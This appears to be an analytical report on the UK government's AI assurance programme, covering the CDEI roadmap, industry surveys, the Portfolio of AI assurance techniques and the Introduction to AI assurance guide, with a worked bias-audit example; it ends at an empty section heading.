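# The UK government's AI assurance portfolio, surveys and guidance

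## What AI assurance is, and what UK firms said held it back

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets relevant criteria. The criteria may come from a law, an organisation's own rules, or a technical standard, which is an agreed and published way of doing or measuring something. Methods of doing this work are called assurance techniques. One is the bias audit, which a company that buys software to sift job applications might commission to find out whether the software turns down women more often than equally qualified men. If the auditor is independent of both the software's developer and the company, this is third-party assurance.

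The idea of AI assurance comes from accountancy. Investors cannot go through a company's books themselves, so they rely on an outside auditor to check the accounts against agreed standards and publish an opinion. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system is in much the same position, since it usually cannot see how the developer built it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government unit, compared AI assurance to financial reporting, product safety, quality management and cyber security in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). It said assurance requires both gathering reliable evidence about a system and presenting it in a form that the people deciding whether to trust the system can use. A test report that only the developer's engineers can follow meets only the first requirement.

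### The CDEI, its roadmap and the five principles

The CDEI, which the government founded in 2018, published a roadmap in December 2021 for a British AI assurance industry that it hoped would be thriving within five years. The CDEI wanted firms that build and buy AI to demand evidence about its risks, and a competitive market of assurers to supply that evidence. Standards bodies were to agree common measures, professional bodies were to find a way to vouch for assurers, and regulators were to turn their concerns about AI into requirements that an assurer could check. The CDEI also wanted companies to open their systems to independent researchers. Much of its case was economic. The British cyber security industry employed 43,000 people full-time in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy, and the CDEI thought AI assurance could grow in a similar way.

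The unit did not last as long as the plan. On 6 February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA). According to the official notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, the new name was meant to reflect its mission more accurately. In January 2025 the unit's staff announced, in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), that their work would pass to the Government Digital Service and the AI Opportunities Unit, both inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). After the unit had closed, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that its remit had stayed the same under the new name, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

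The government has since abolished DSIT too, on 21 July 2026, and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, as Information Matters reported in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026). Work on assurance policy had continued after the unit that started it closed, and in June 2026 the government set up a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

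Throughout these changes the programme has worked alongside five principles from the government's white paper on AI regulation of March 2023:

- safety, which includes being secure and robust
- transparency, meaning that people can find out, as far as is appropriate, how an organisation uses a system and how the system reaches its decisions
- fairness
- accountability, meaning that somebody is clearly responsible for overseeing the system
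- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge an AI system's decision and have harm put right

No Act of Parliament obliges firms to follow the principles, and the white paper left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields under powers they already had. Firms that use AI must still obey the general law, such as the law on data protection and discrimination. But auditors need definite criteria, and the word "fairness" does not provide them. In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still found the law in this area "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the regulators.

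### The temperature check of 2022

A year after the roadmap, the CDEI published the *Industry temperature check* (2022), its first evidence on what kept firms from using assurance. The evidence came from four sources. The technology minister hosted two roundtables in March and April 2022, one for AI developers and one for firms that sell assurance. The CDEI and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, held a symposium with talks and workshops. CDEI staff interviewed people from start-ups, smaller firms and multinationals. An online survey, announced on 10 October in the CDEI's *Research into AI assurance methods* (2022), drew 41 respondents.

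The survey focused on recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles (roughly, self-driving cars and the systems that link them to their surroundings). The CDEI said in its launch post, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), that it had chosen sectors with different risks. Recruitment software may discriminate, financial systems attract fraud and cyberattacks, and vehicles can kill people.

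The CDEI grouped the obstacles that participants described into four types:

- **Workforce.** Staff who build AI often do not know what risks are peculiar to it, or know and lack the skills to reduce them. Staff who buy AI are often unaware that they may have to monitor it afterwards.
- **Organisational.** Senior managers who have never heard of responsible AI do not pay for it. Adopting a technical standard also takes money and labour, which small firms have least of.
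- **Market.** Assurance providers each use their own metrics and methods, so a customer cannot easily compare them.
- **Governance.** Firms hesitate to spend on a technique that future regulation may make irrelevant.

Participants tended to prefer outside assurers to in-house checks, because outsiders are impartial, but they doubted the quality of the assurance on offer. They wanted certification (an independent body's statement that something meets set requirements) or accreditation (a check that the assurers are competent).

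Survey respondents also chose the three most pressing barriers in their sector, and the CDEI used these choices to rate the barriers by priority. The table below shows these ratings, taken from the CDEI's cross-sector table, and the remedies it proposed. A dash means the CDEI marked the barrier as not identified in that sector.

| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
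| Lack of knowledge and skills | High | High | High | An e-learning module; guidance on recruitment tools |
| Unaware of assurance techniques | Medium | High | Low | A database of tools, forthcoming from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries |
| Unaware of standards | – | High | Medium | The AI Standards Hub, a government-backed website |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High | The CDEI's 2021 guide to AI assurance |
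| No recognition for assurance efforts | – | Low | High | A CDEI report on governing self-driving vehicles |
| Lack of signposted good practice | – | High | High | The Portfolio, a forthcoming collection of case studies |
| Regulatory uncertainty | – | High | Low | The forthcoming white paper; work with regulators |

A lack of skills was the only barrier rated high in every sector. Other differences between the sectors fit their circumstances. Recruitment firms mostly buy their AI, and some assumed the supplier had already done the necessary checks. Financial firms have a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and long experience of audit. They were wary of new standards and wanted to know how to extend their existing procedures to cover AI. Vehicle makers wanted a certificate or quality mark to show customers.

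Nearly all the remedies are reading material, which helps firms that do not know which techniques exist but does little for those that know and cannot afford them. The CDEI's table of remedies has no row for cost, although the CDEI had called cost a particularly big barrier for small firms. The table includes the indifference of senior managers only as part of "lack of demand". To address weak demand, the CDEI offered a guide it had published a year earlier, alongside the roadmap, but firms were still reporting weak demand after that guide became available.

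The ratings are very weak evidence because they come from only 41 respondents in three sectors, an average of fewer than 14 per sector. The CDEI acknowledged that the recruitment sector had a smaller sample, which might explain its empty cells. It did not publish the number of respondents in each sector or the share of votes that made a barrier "high". In a group of ten, one changed vote moves a barrier's share by ten percentage points. The roundtables and the symposium had a different weakness, because people who accept an invitation to discuss AI assurance are already interested in it, and some were selling it. Participants strongly held the view that assurance gives a company a competitive edge, but the CDEI did not separate the sellers' opinions from the buyers'.

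The report is also internally inconsistent. Its written account of recruitment lists regulatory uncertainty as one of three key barriers, because the sector has no regulator of its own, but the cell for that barrier is blank in the recruitment table. Lack of awareness of standards among vehicle firms is a medium priority in the cross-sector table and a high one in the vehicle table. "Relevant standards not available" is rated high in the finance and vehicle tables but has no row in the cross-sector table. The written accounts may have relied on the interviews while the tables reflected the survey, which would explain the mismatch over recruitment but not the disagreements between tables.

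Vehicle firms complained that relevant standards did not exist, although a public database listed more than 175 for connected and automated driving. The CDEI concluded that the firms did not know what was available, and recommended better signposting. This may be right, but those standards cover the whole field and might not include what a particular firm needs, such as an agreed way to test a machine-learning system for recognising pedestrians. The survey results cannot show whether firms were unaware of existing standards, which a catalogue could fix, or needed new ones.

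The temperature check is useful as a list of complaints that people in these industries made, but it is unreliable as a ranking of them.

### The larger survey of 2024

The RTA commissioned a much bigger study two years later. The consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders from the same three sectors as before. Houghton and King (2024) summarised the results in *AI Assurance Taxonomies* in June. In November, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) combined the results with an economic study of the assurance market and another firm's focus groups of 35 members of the public.

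DSIT's most prominent figure on compliance was that 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. DSIT attributed it to "survey respondents" in general, but Houghton and King specified that the compliance questions went only to leaders whose organisations already used AI. The figure also measures comfort rather than compliance, so it may include overconfident managers whose systems don't comply and leave out careful ones whose systems do.

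The leaders' most common reason for discomfort was limited understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), followed by limited understanding of assurance techniques (50%) and of AI assurance more broadly (48%). In 2022 the CDEI had offered the coming white paper as its remedy for regulatory uncertainty, but regulation was still the top reason when DG Cities reported, about a year after the white paper came out. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so we can't tell whether the problem had become smaller in the meantime.

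DG Cities also asked which assurance techniques respondents were familiar with.

| Technique | What it involves | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be | 98% |
| Performance testing | Measuring how well a system does its task | 94% |
| Compliance audit | Checking a system or organisation against laws or rules | 94% |
| Bias audit | Checking whether a system treats groups of people unfairly | 62% |
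| Conformity assessment | Checking formally that a product meets specified requirements | 61% |
| Model card | A short document on a model's purpose, performance and limits | 37% |
| Red teaming | Attacking or tricking a system on purpose to expose its faults | 35% |

The high figures at the top of this table don't show that British firms know how to assess the risks of AI. Almost every manager has come across a risk assessment, if only for fire safety or a building site, and Houghton and King remarked that respondents recognised terms from established business processes. The figures fall as the techniques become more specific to AI. People can also recognise a term without knowing how to use the technique, and Houghton and King's summary contains no result from a question that tested knowledge or asked whether a firm had ever applied the technique to an AI system. Some survey designers include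 an invented term in such a list to see how many people claim to know it. Without such a control, even the 35% figure for red teaming could be too high.

Other answers in the same study give reason to doubt that familiarity was near-universal. Half of the leaders who explained their discomfort over compliance blamed a limited understanding of assurance techniques. Only half of the respondents told DG Cities that words such as "audit" and "assessment" differed in meaning, and those who tried to explain the difference did not quite agree. One placed testing before a product's release and both audit and assessment after it, while others thought a firm could also carry out an assessment during development.

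Only 10% of respondents preferred the government's term, "AI assurance", as the name for checking that AI works and is used as intended, while 30% preferred "AI governance" and 20% preferred "AI quality assurance". A banker told the interviewers that "AI assurance" was "too woolly" and did not mention risk. Low awareness of AI assurance could therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar name rather than a missing practice. For example, a bank that tests its credit models every quarter but files the work under risk management may tell a surveyor that it knows little about AI assurance. The survey provides no way to estimate how much of the low awareness this explains.

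The focus groups involved 35 members of the public, the people assurance is meant to reassure. Participants had little interest in the details unless the stakes were high, as in medical diagnosis. They looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a quality mark. They cared as much about who had done the checking as how, and DSIT reported that they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. DSIT used this finding to argue for more third-party assurance. A group of 35 cannot represent the British public, but the finding is what the comparison with accountancy would predict.

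### Financial firms and their suppliers' word

Many businesses rely on the kind of assurance that the focus groups distrusted. The most recent evidence comes from finance, where the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry's AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to the technology news site DIGIT, in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms classed as highly material, the share from outside suppliers rose from 35% to 53%.

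Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' assurances. Both figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's report on the survey. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, but the question was different, so the two results do not show a trend. The sample is again modest, the answers are self-reported, and the regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

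Even so, these companies are among the most closely supervised in Britain and have more practice at audit than almost any others. In 2022, recruitment firms assumed that the supplier had done the checking, which the CDEI attributed to a lack of in-house expertise. Banks and insurers have more expertise, but most of them also rely on what the supplier tells them. They may have little choice, because a vendor knows its own model best and need not show customers how it works. 34% of respondents told the regulators that limited transparency held back their use of outside AI. Buyers can still monitor how a system behaves once it is running. Yet while 94% of the firms that completed the questionnaire had a firm-wide policy, set of principles or standard for AI, DIGIT reported that only about half carried out ongoing monitoring.

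## The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques

Firms told the CDEI in 2022 that they lacked pointers to good practice, and the government promised them a collection of real examples by the spring in its March 2023 white paper. The CDEI launched the Portfolio on GOV.UK on 7 June 2023.

The CDEI compiled the first edition with techUK, and the law firm Burges Salmon counted 14 case studies in it. Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists contributors including the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the oil company Shell, the chip maker Nvidia and Babl AI, which audits hiring software. Organisations submit write-ups of their own work, and the CDEI's launch post, *From principles to practice* (2023), invited later submissions from any sector.

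Visitors can search the Portfolio by technique, sector, type of AI, business function or white paper principle. DSIT's guidance page, *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, recommends it to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or buys AI. The page also says that inclusion "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation". The entries by Nvidia and the Turing Institute do not repeat this notice, so a buyer who arrives from a search engine can read a supplier's account on a government website without seeing it.

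Whittaker's *AI assurance techniques*, an undated note for Burges Salmon, counted 72 entries in the Portfolio. He wrote it after the CDEI became the RTA and probably before the unit's work moved elsewhere in January 2025. GOV.UK's technical index, *Document type*, listed 75 entries in both June and November 2026. The index doesn't date them, so the month of the latest addition is unclear. If Whittaker's count is from 2024, the Portfolio gained 58 entries in its first year and a half and a net three in the nearly two years after that.

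### The eight techniques

DSIT defines eight techniques and marks which of them suit each of seven stages in an AI system's life: scoping, data gathering and preparation, modelling and design, development, deployment, live operation and monitoring, and retirement.

| Technique | What it involves | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Predicting a system's effects on equality, human rights, data protection, the environment or other matters | All except retirement |
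| Impact evaluation | Looking back at such effects once the system is in place | Live operation and retirement |
| Bias audit | Checking the input data and the system's decisions or classifications for unfair bias | Development to live operation |
| Compliance audit | Reviewing whether a company follows its own policies, outside regulations or the law | All seven |
| Certification | An independent body's statement that it has tested a product, service, organisation or person and found that it meets objective standards | Data gathering to live operation |
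| Conformity assessment | Checking, before a product reaches the market, that it meets the expectations specified or claimed for it | Modelling to live operation |
| Performance testing | Measuring performance against numerical requirements or benchmarks set in advance | Modelling to live operation |
| Formal verification | Using mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement | Modelling to live operation |

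Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for tumours in scans. Before buying it, the hospital would use an impact assessment to consider what might happen to patients whose tumours the software misses. In a performance test, staff would run the software on old scans with known diagnoses and compare the share of tumours it found with a minimum they had set. A year later, they would use an impact evaluation to find out what had happened to real patients.

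Formal verification can give more certainty than testing because a proof covers every input the requirement allows for, not only the inputs somebody tried. However, engineers must first write the requirement in mathematical terms. They can do this for a rule that a pump never exceeds a maximum dose, but not easily for "recognises tumours", since nobody has an exact mathematical definition of what a tumour looks like.

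DSIT's table of stages doesn't quite match its definitions. A bias audit includes the input data, but the table leaves bias audits out of the data-gathering stage, when unfair data would be easiest to fix. Conformity assessment takes place before a product enters the market, yet the table also marks it for live operation, perhaps because a supplier may need to repeat it after an update. The categories also overlap, since DSIT counts certification as a form of conformity assessment. The Portfolio's search filter lists eleven techniques, adding data assurance, risk assessment and "assurance warranty" to the eight that DSIT defines. Risk assessment, despite missing from the definitions, was the technique that most managers recognised in the 2024 survey.

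### The form of an entry

Entries follow a common form. The organisation describes its technique, usually relates it to the white paper's principles, explains why it took this approach, and lists the benefits and limitations. Entries end with links to further reading and relevant standards. The form has no heading for results, so an organisation can complete it without reporting any measurements.

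Contributors use the limitations field very unevenly. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, submitted a procedure for employers who want to involve workers when they introduce AI. IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* relates the procedure to all five principles at some length but has two sentences on limitations. The only limitation listed is that the guide does not specify how to select a good technical auditor, which is a serious gap because the procedure depends on technical audits.

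Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management* describes its technique's faults more fully. The technique, SHAP, explains a particular prediction by dividing it among the facts the model used. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant. Given only one applicant's income, it would predict 16%; given only her missed payments, 20%; given both, 30%. Income therefore adds 6 points if it is included first and 10 if it is included second, and SHAP assigns it the average, 8. Missed payments add 10 or 14 points, for an average of 12. The two contributions sum to the 20-point difference between this applicant and the average.

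The amount of computation grows quickly, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, which passes a billion at thirty facts. Nvidia acknowledges this and says that its approach solves the problem by running SHAP on graphics processors, which are Nvidia's main product. It also concedes that the results can be very sensitive to the input data, that data scientists in practice calculate only approximate values, and that the contributions are not causes. These admissions are useful, but a bank would also want to know how often the explanations misled anyone, and the entry contains no such figure.

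### Assurance cases and the Turing Institute's platform

The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's entry, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, describes a free, open-source tool for writing assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system has a particular property. Engineers in health, energy and transport have used these arguments for decades to show that equipment is safe, and the platform extends them to ethical goals such as fairness. *Fair by design* (2024) points out that this meaning of "assurance" is narrower than the government's, because the CDEI was interested in building confidence in AI generally.

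A team brings a project to the platform, ideally early in the design, and builds the argument step by step. It can start from templates and comment on cases that others have made public. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a digital replica of British airspace, describes the parts of a case. A goal claim sits at the top. Context limits the claim to a particular use, and strategies group the supporting claims and evidence. The team also records its assumptions and justifications.

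A hospital, for example, might claim that its triage software treats ethnic groups fairly. The context would be adults arriving at one emergency department. The argument would cover both the training data and the software's decisions. Evidence about the decisions might be a test in which error rates for any two groups differed by less than two percentage points. The hospital would state its assumption that next year's patients will resemble last year's, and justify the two-point limit.

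The entry describes a tool and does not report that any AI system was assured. As evidence, the developers link to a policy report on the platform's use in digital mental healthcare, an article on the method, and the software itself. They acknowledge that a good case needs many people and may take significant time, which can be an obstacle for large or scattered teams. They suggest that a team can scale the effort to the project.

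They don't discuss how an outsider should judge a finished case. In the hospital's case, an auditor might accept every test result and still think two percentage points is too many. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which draws on discussions about certifying autonomous machinery, identifies this as a central difficulty. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria are hard to find. The paper also cites research that found no plausible justification for using the available methods of scoring confidence in such arguments to decide whether to deploy critical systems. An assurance case is still valuable because it makes the reasoning visible.

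### AI that the security services buy

The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* addresses how to check a system that somebody else built, a problem that banks also have. This entry also presents a method rather than a check on a named system.

The method centres on a system card, a structured document with sections on law, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The supplier and customer fill it in together. The evidence might include red-teaming results, compliance with cyber security standards, and performance figures for each demographic group. The contract requires the supplier to share information. The customer then assesses the card, makes named people accountable for the decision, and continues to check the system after deployment.

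The entry links to a full report and a policy brief but contains no completed card or account of a trial, perhaps because of secrecy. The Institute admits that the method requires expertise from several disciplines and considerable organisational capacity, and that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything relevant with a government customer.

The contract clauses are the most useful part, because a customer has more power to get evidence before signing than afterwards. They probably work better for an intelligence agency than for most buyers, because a supplier that wants a government contract may accept terms it would refuse a small recruitment firm.

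### Qualitest's work for NHS England

One entry is titled "Supporting NHS England to Future-Proof Their QA Practices with AI". QA is quality assurance, the testing and other checks that keep faults out of software. The title could mean either that Qualitest, a software testing company, used AI to test the health service's ordinary software, or that it assured an AI system.

It did neither, according to the long quotations from the entry that the health technology news site HTN published. NHS England expected to receive more software with AI in it and wanted its testing procedures ready beforehand, since learning during a project might delay important systems and affect patients. Qualitest's data scientists studied how software reached the organisation and where its existing checks would need additions. They then went through the life of a machine-learning system using CRISP-DM, a standard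 industry model that runs from understanding the business need to deployment. For each phase, they described where defects could enter, what they might look like, and how to prevent or test for them.

This was consultancy on how to assure AI in future. The evidence of success is Qualitest's own statement that NHS England had taken "leading steps" to prepare and would now reduce its risk and bring products into use faster. HTN's account has no figures for defects caught or time saved, and it quotes none of the entry's limitations. Such figures could not have existed before any AI software had gone through the new procedures, but a later update could have included them.

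Some other entries concern actual systems. HTN also describes one in which the consultancy Best Practice AI prepared a public, non-technical explanation of a medical symptom checker. The Food Standards Agency wrote about a prototype that helps choose which businesses to inspect for hygiene, and the testing company Resaro wrote about a bias audit of testimonials written by language models. So the Portfolio mixes methods, products, advice and finished checks, and a reader has to open an entry to find out which kind it is.

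### The OECD catalogue and the World Privacy Forum's review

British case studies also go into the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which covers software, procedures, training and ways of measuring AI systems, along with examples of their use. Anyone can propose a tool, and the catalogue has kept growing, while the Portfolio has not. A tool added on 12 November 2026 grades the security of the connectors AI agents use to reach outside tools and data.

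The OECD has described the British entries more generously than DSIT, which claims only that they illustrate the available options. A post on the OECD's website, *UK and OECD.AI come together to give AI actors a valuable resource*, presented them as high-quality use cases and examples of assurance "effectively applied". The OECD's copy of the Nvidia entry, *Explainable AI for credit risk management* (2023), keeps the paragraph on shortcomings but omits the section on the white paper's principles.

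The catalogue was among the targets of a critical review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, examined more than 30 items from governments and international bodies, of which 18 fully met their definition of an AI governance tool: a means of mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks. They also went through research published between 2017 and 2023 and picked out three measures that scholars had criticised:

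- SHAP, the method in Nvidia's entry.
- LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model to the system's behaviour on similar inputs.
- The four-fifths rule, an American guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring. If an employer takes 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which falls below the rule's threshold of 80%.

Kaye and Dixon called some uses of these measures "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. Seven of the 18 tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the measures, or software based on the four-fifths rule.

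The Portfolio was not among the 18, so we can infer little about it from that percentage. The only British tool in the sample was a data protection toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, and Kaye and Dixon did not flag it. They counted the whole OECD catalogue as one of the seven because of 15 entries for tools and metrics. Nvidia's case study was not one of the 15, although it had been in the catalogue since September 2023. Kaye and Dixon discussed the Portfolio separately and noted that some of its techniques used SHAP, citing Nvidia's entry as an example.

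The count is also crude, because it treats mentioning a method the same as using it. An American government framework counted because it mentioned IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit as an example of guidance worth considering. Singapore's software counted because it runs SHAP on a company's model, which is much more likely to affect a real decision. With only 18 tools, reclassifying one would change the result by more than five percentage points.

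Kaye and Dixon's more general argument applies better to the Portfolio. They argue that whoever publishes a collection of tools acts as a gatekeeper and has a responsibility for the quality of those tools. They also point out that techUK helped to develop the Portfolio while some of its members, including Deloitte, Holistic AI, Mind Foundry and Nvidia, sold products featured there. A trade association is an obvious source of examples, but it is poorly placed to reject weak ones from its members.

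### What a reader can rely on

DSIT describes no procedure for verifying the claims in an entry, and companies have no reason to submit a bias audit that missed an obvious bias or a test that the client found useless. The 75 favourable accounts on the government's website are therefore similar to the customer stories on a software company's website, and they do not show how often a technique works.

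Voluntary submission also affects which techniques appear. Computer Weekly noted that the launch collection contained no adversarial audits, in which an outsider investigates a system without the owner's cooperation. The Spanish auditing firm Eticas does this for systems whose developers won't arrange an audit themselves. Such audits can embarrass the company investigated, so suppliers are unlikely to submit them as case studies. The same article cited a warning from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, that a badly designed audit can distract from harm or even excuse it ("audit-washing"), especially if a company sets the goals for its own assessment.

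However, the CDEI set out to show what existed, and the Portfolio does that reasonably well. A manager who has never heard of red teaming can search for their industry, see what others have tried and find an organisation to ask. Unverified descriptions are much better than nothing for this purpose, and requiring proof might have kept out small firms and early experiments. A compulsory results field, even if the answer was "none yet", would have taken contributors little effort and helped readers a good deal.

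The Portfolio is a poor basis for choosing a supplier or deciding whether a system is good enough to use. Other official documents don't settle these questions either. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of 37 British and EU documents on assurance in public services, found that the documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. DSIT addressed the quality of assurers in a separate policy paper, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

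There appears to be no published study of who uses the Portfolio. On its guidance page, DSIT gives no figures for visitors or for firms that adopted a technique after reading about it. Without such figures, even the modest claim that the Portfolio helps firms discover assurance techniques is plausible but untested.

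## The Introduction to AI assurance guide

DSIT published *Introduction to AI assurance* on 12 February 2024, six days after the CDEI became the RTA. The guide is for readers new to the subject and explains concepts rather than technical detail. A free guide is a cheap way to reduce the skills shortage that firms reported in 2022.

DSIT divides assurance into three steps:

- **Measure.** Gather data on how the system works, both figures and descriptions, along with documents about its design and management.
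- **Evaluate.** Judge the system's risks and effects, for example by comparing the measurements with benchmarks in a standard or a regulator's guidance.
- **Communicate.** Present the findings to colleagues, customers or the public in a report, a dashboard or, in the long term, a certificate.

A firm can apply these steps to four things. Training data is the information an AI model learns from. The model is the result of that training, such as GPT-4. The system is the product that people use, such as ChatGPT. The operational context is how an organisation uses the system, including whom it affects and who is liable when it goes wrong. A firm that checks only the model can miss serious problems. For instance, a model might rank job applicants accurately in tests and still do harm at a company where nobody looks at the people it ranks low.

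DSIT also says that low-risk uses need fewer techniques and high-risk uses need a more robust combination. It provides no scale for deciding which uses are high-risk or how many techniques are enough.

The guide ends with five actions for organisations:

1. Consider existing law, such as data protection law and the Equality Act 2010.
2. Train staff, using free material from the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Standards Hub.
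3. Review internal governance, so that problems quickly reach somebody with the authority to act.
4. Look out for new guidance from regulators.
5. Consider helping to write technical standards, work in which small firms are underrepresented.

These are sensible preparations, but a firm could complete all five without testing a single AI system.

### A recruitment sift in three steps

One example in the guide is a bias audit at a growing company that has built its own software to sift job applications. The company brings in a third-party auditor, who agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures which candidates the software passes. The auditor finds that candidates from one area pass more often. DSIT gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

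Suppose 600 people apply. In the measuring step, the auditor finds that 160 of the 400 applicants from area A pass (40%), and 50 of the 200 from area B (25%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.625, so an applicant from area B is five-eighths as likely to pass as one from area A. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if the software passed people from both areas at the same underlying rate, fewer than one in a thousand such samples would show a gap this large.

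The evaluating step is harder because the gap alone does not show discrimination. The Equality Act protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, but address is not one of them. Applicants from area A might also have more of the experience the job requires. However, an address can act as a proxy, meaning it carries information about something else, such as ethnicity. Software that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can therefore still disadvantage an ethnic group.

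The auditor therefore needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, sex, age and disability status, and how many declined to give these details. The auditor also needs their qualifications, to compare applicants who are similarly qualified. The next table shows what the auditor might find in the data on ethnicity. It assumes the software passes 40% of every ethnic group in area A and 25% of every ethnic group in area B.

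| Ethnic minority share of applicants | White applicants who pass | Ethnic minority applicants who pass | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in both areas | 168 of 480 (35.0%) | 42 of 120 (35.0%) | 1.00 |
| 20% in A, 70% in B | 143 of 380 (37.6%) | 67 of 220 (30.5%) | 0.81 |
| 5% in A, 90% in B | 157 of 400 (39.3%) | 53 of 200 (26.5%) | 0.68 |

The gap between the areas is the same in every row, but the gap between ethnic groups ranges from zero to almost as large as the gap between areas. From addresses alone, the auditor can't tell which row is the real one.

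### The American ratio and the British test

American employers can compare ratios like these with the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below the threshold as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 1978). The rule covers groups defined by race, sex and ethnicity, so it would not apply to the ratio of 0.625 between two areas. The ratio of 0.81 would narrowly pass. The ratio of 0.68 between ethnic groups would count as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer would then generally have to show that the sift was a valid way to choose people for the job.

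The threshold is only a rule of thumb. According to the EEOC, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The gap in the middle row of the table is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it easily would be with ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates. Agencies look first at the whole hiring process, and if that shows no adverse impact, they usually leave individual stages such as a sift alone.

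The rule may not survive much longer. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out. Another National Law Review article reported that the EEOC expected to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretation, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

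British law has no equivalent number. Under the Equality Act, a tribunal asks whether a practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. If it does, the employer must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither a ratio of 0.81 nor one of 0.68 therefore settles whether a practice is lawful in Britain. A fire service might be able to justify choosing on-call firefighters who live near the station, but a company whose staff all work from home would struggle to justify the same preference.

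The auditor should use the communicating step to report the counts behind the percentages, the groups compared, the missing data and the reason for choosing the measure. In DSIT's version, the auditor presents recommendations to the developers and helps them fix the software. The story doesn't mention the people the software has already rejected. If applicants from area B had passed at area A's rate, 80 would have gone through instead of 50, so the company would have to decide whether to look at the rejected applications again.

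Helping with the repairs also gives the auditor a conflict of interest. If the same auditor tests the software a year later, it will be judging its own work, which accountancy's independence rules are meant to prevent.

### The standards for a bias audit

DSIT argues that assurance needs technical standards because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". To show how standards help, it matches the questions in a bias audit with documents from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, and from IEEE, an engineers' association.

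| Question | Documents DSIT names |
|---|---|
| What do "bias" and "fairness" mean here, and what are we trying to measure? | IEEE P7003; ISO/IEC TR 24027 |
| Which organisational processes support fairness? | ISO/IEC 42001; ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Which methods and metrics will we use to measure bias? | ISO/IEC TR 24027; ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
| What result is acceptable, and is some bias acceptable? | ISO/IEC TR 24027; ISO/IEC 12791 |

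DSIT doesn't answer the last question, which decides whether the company can use its software. It names two documents but gives no ratio, limit or method of setting one. "TR" stands for technical report, which ISO uses to inform readers rather than to set requirements. By DSIT's own maxim, a company that finds a ratio of 0.81 therefore gets advice, though this is the question for which it most needs a standard.

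There are good reasons not to publish a universal limit, because the acceptable gap depends on the job, the law and how well the alternatives work, and employers might do only enough to meet it. But DSIT could have told companies to choose their own limit before they see the results and to record their reasons. Otherwise, a company that gets 0.81 can set its limit at 0.8 afterwards.

### Weaknesses of the guide

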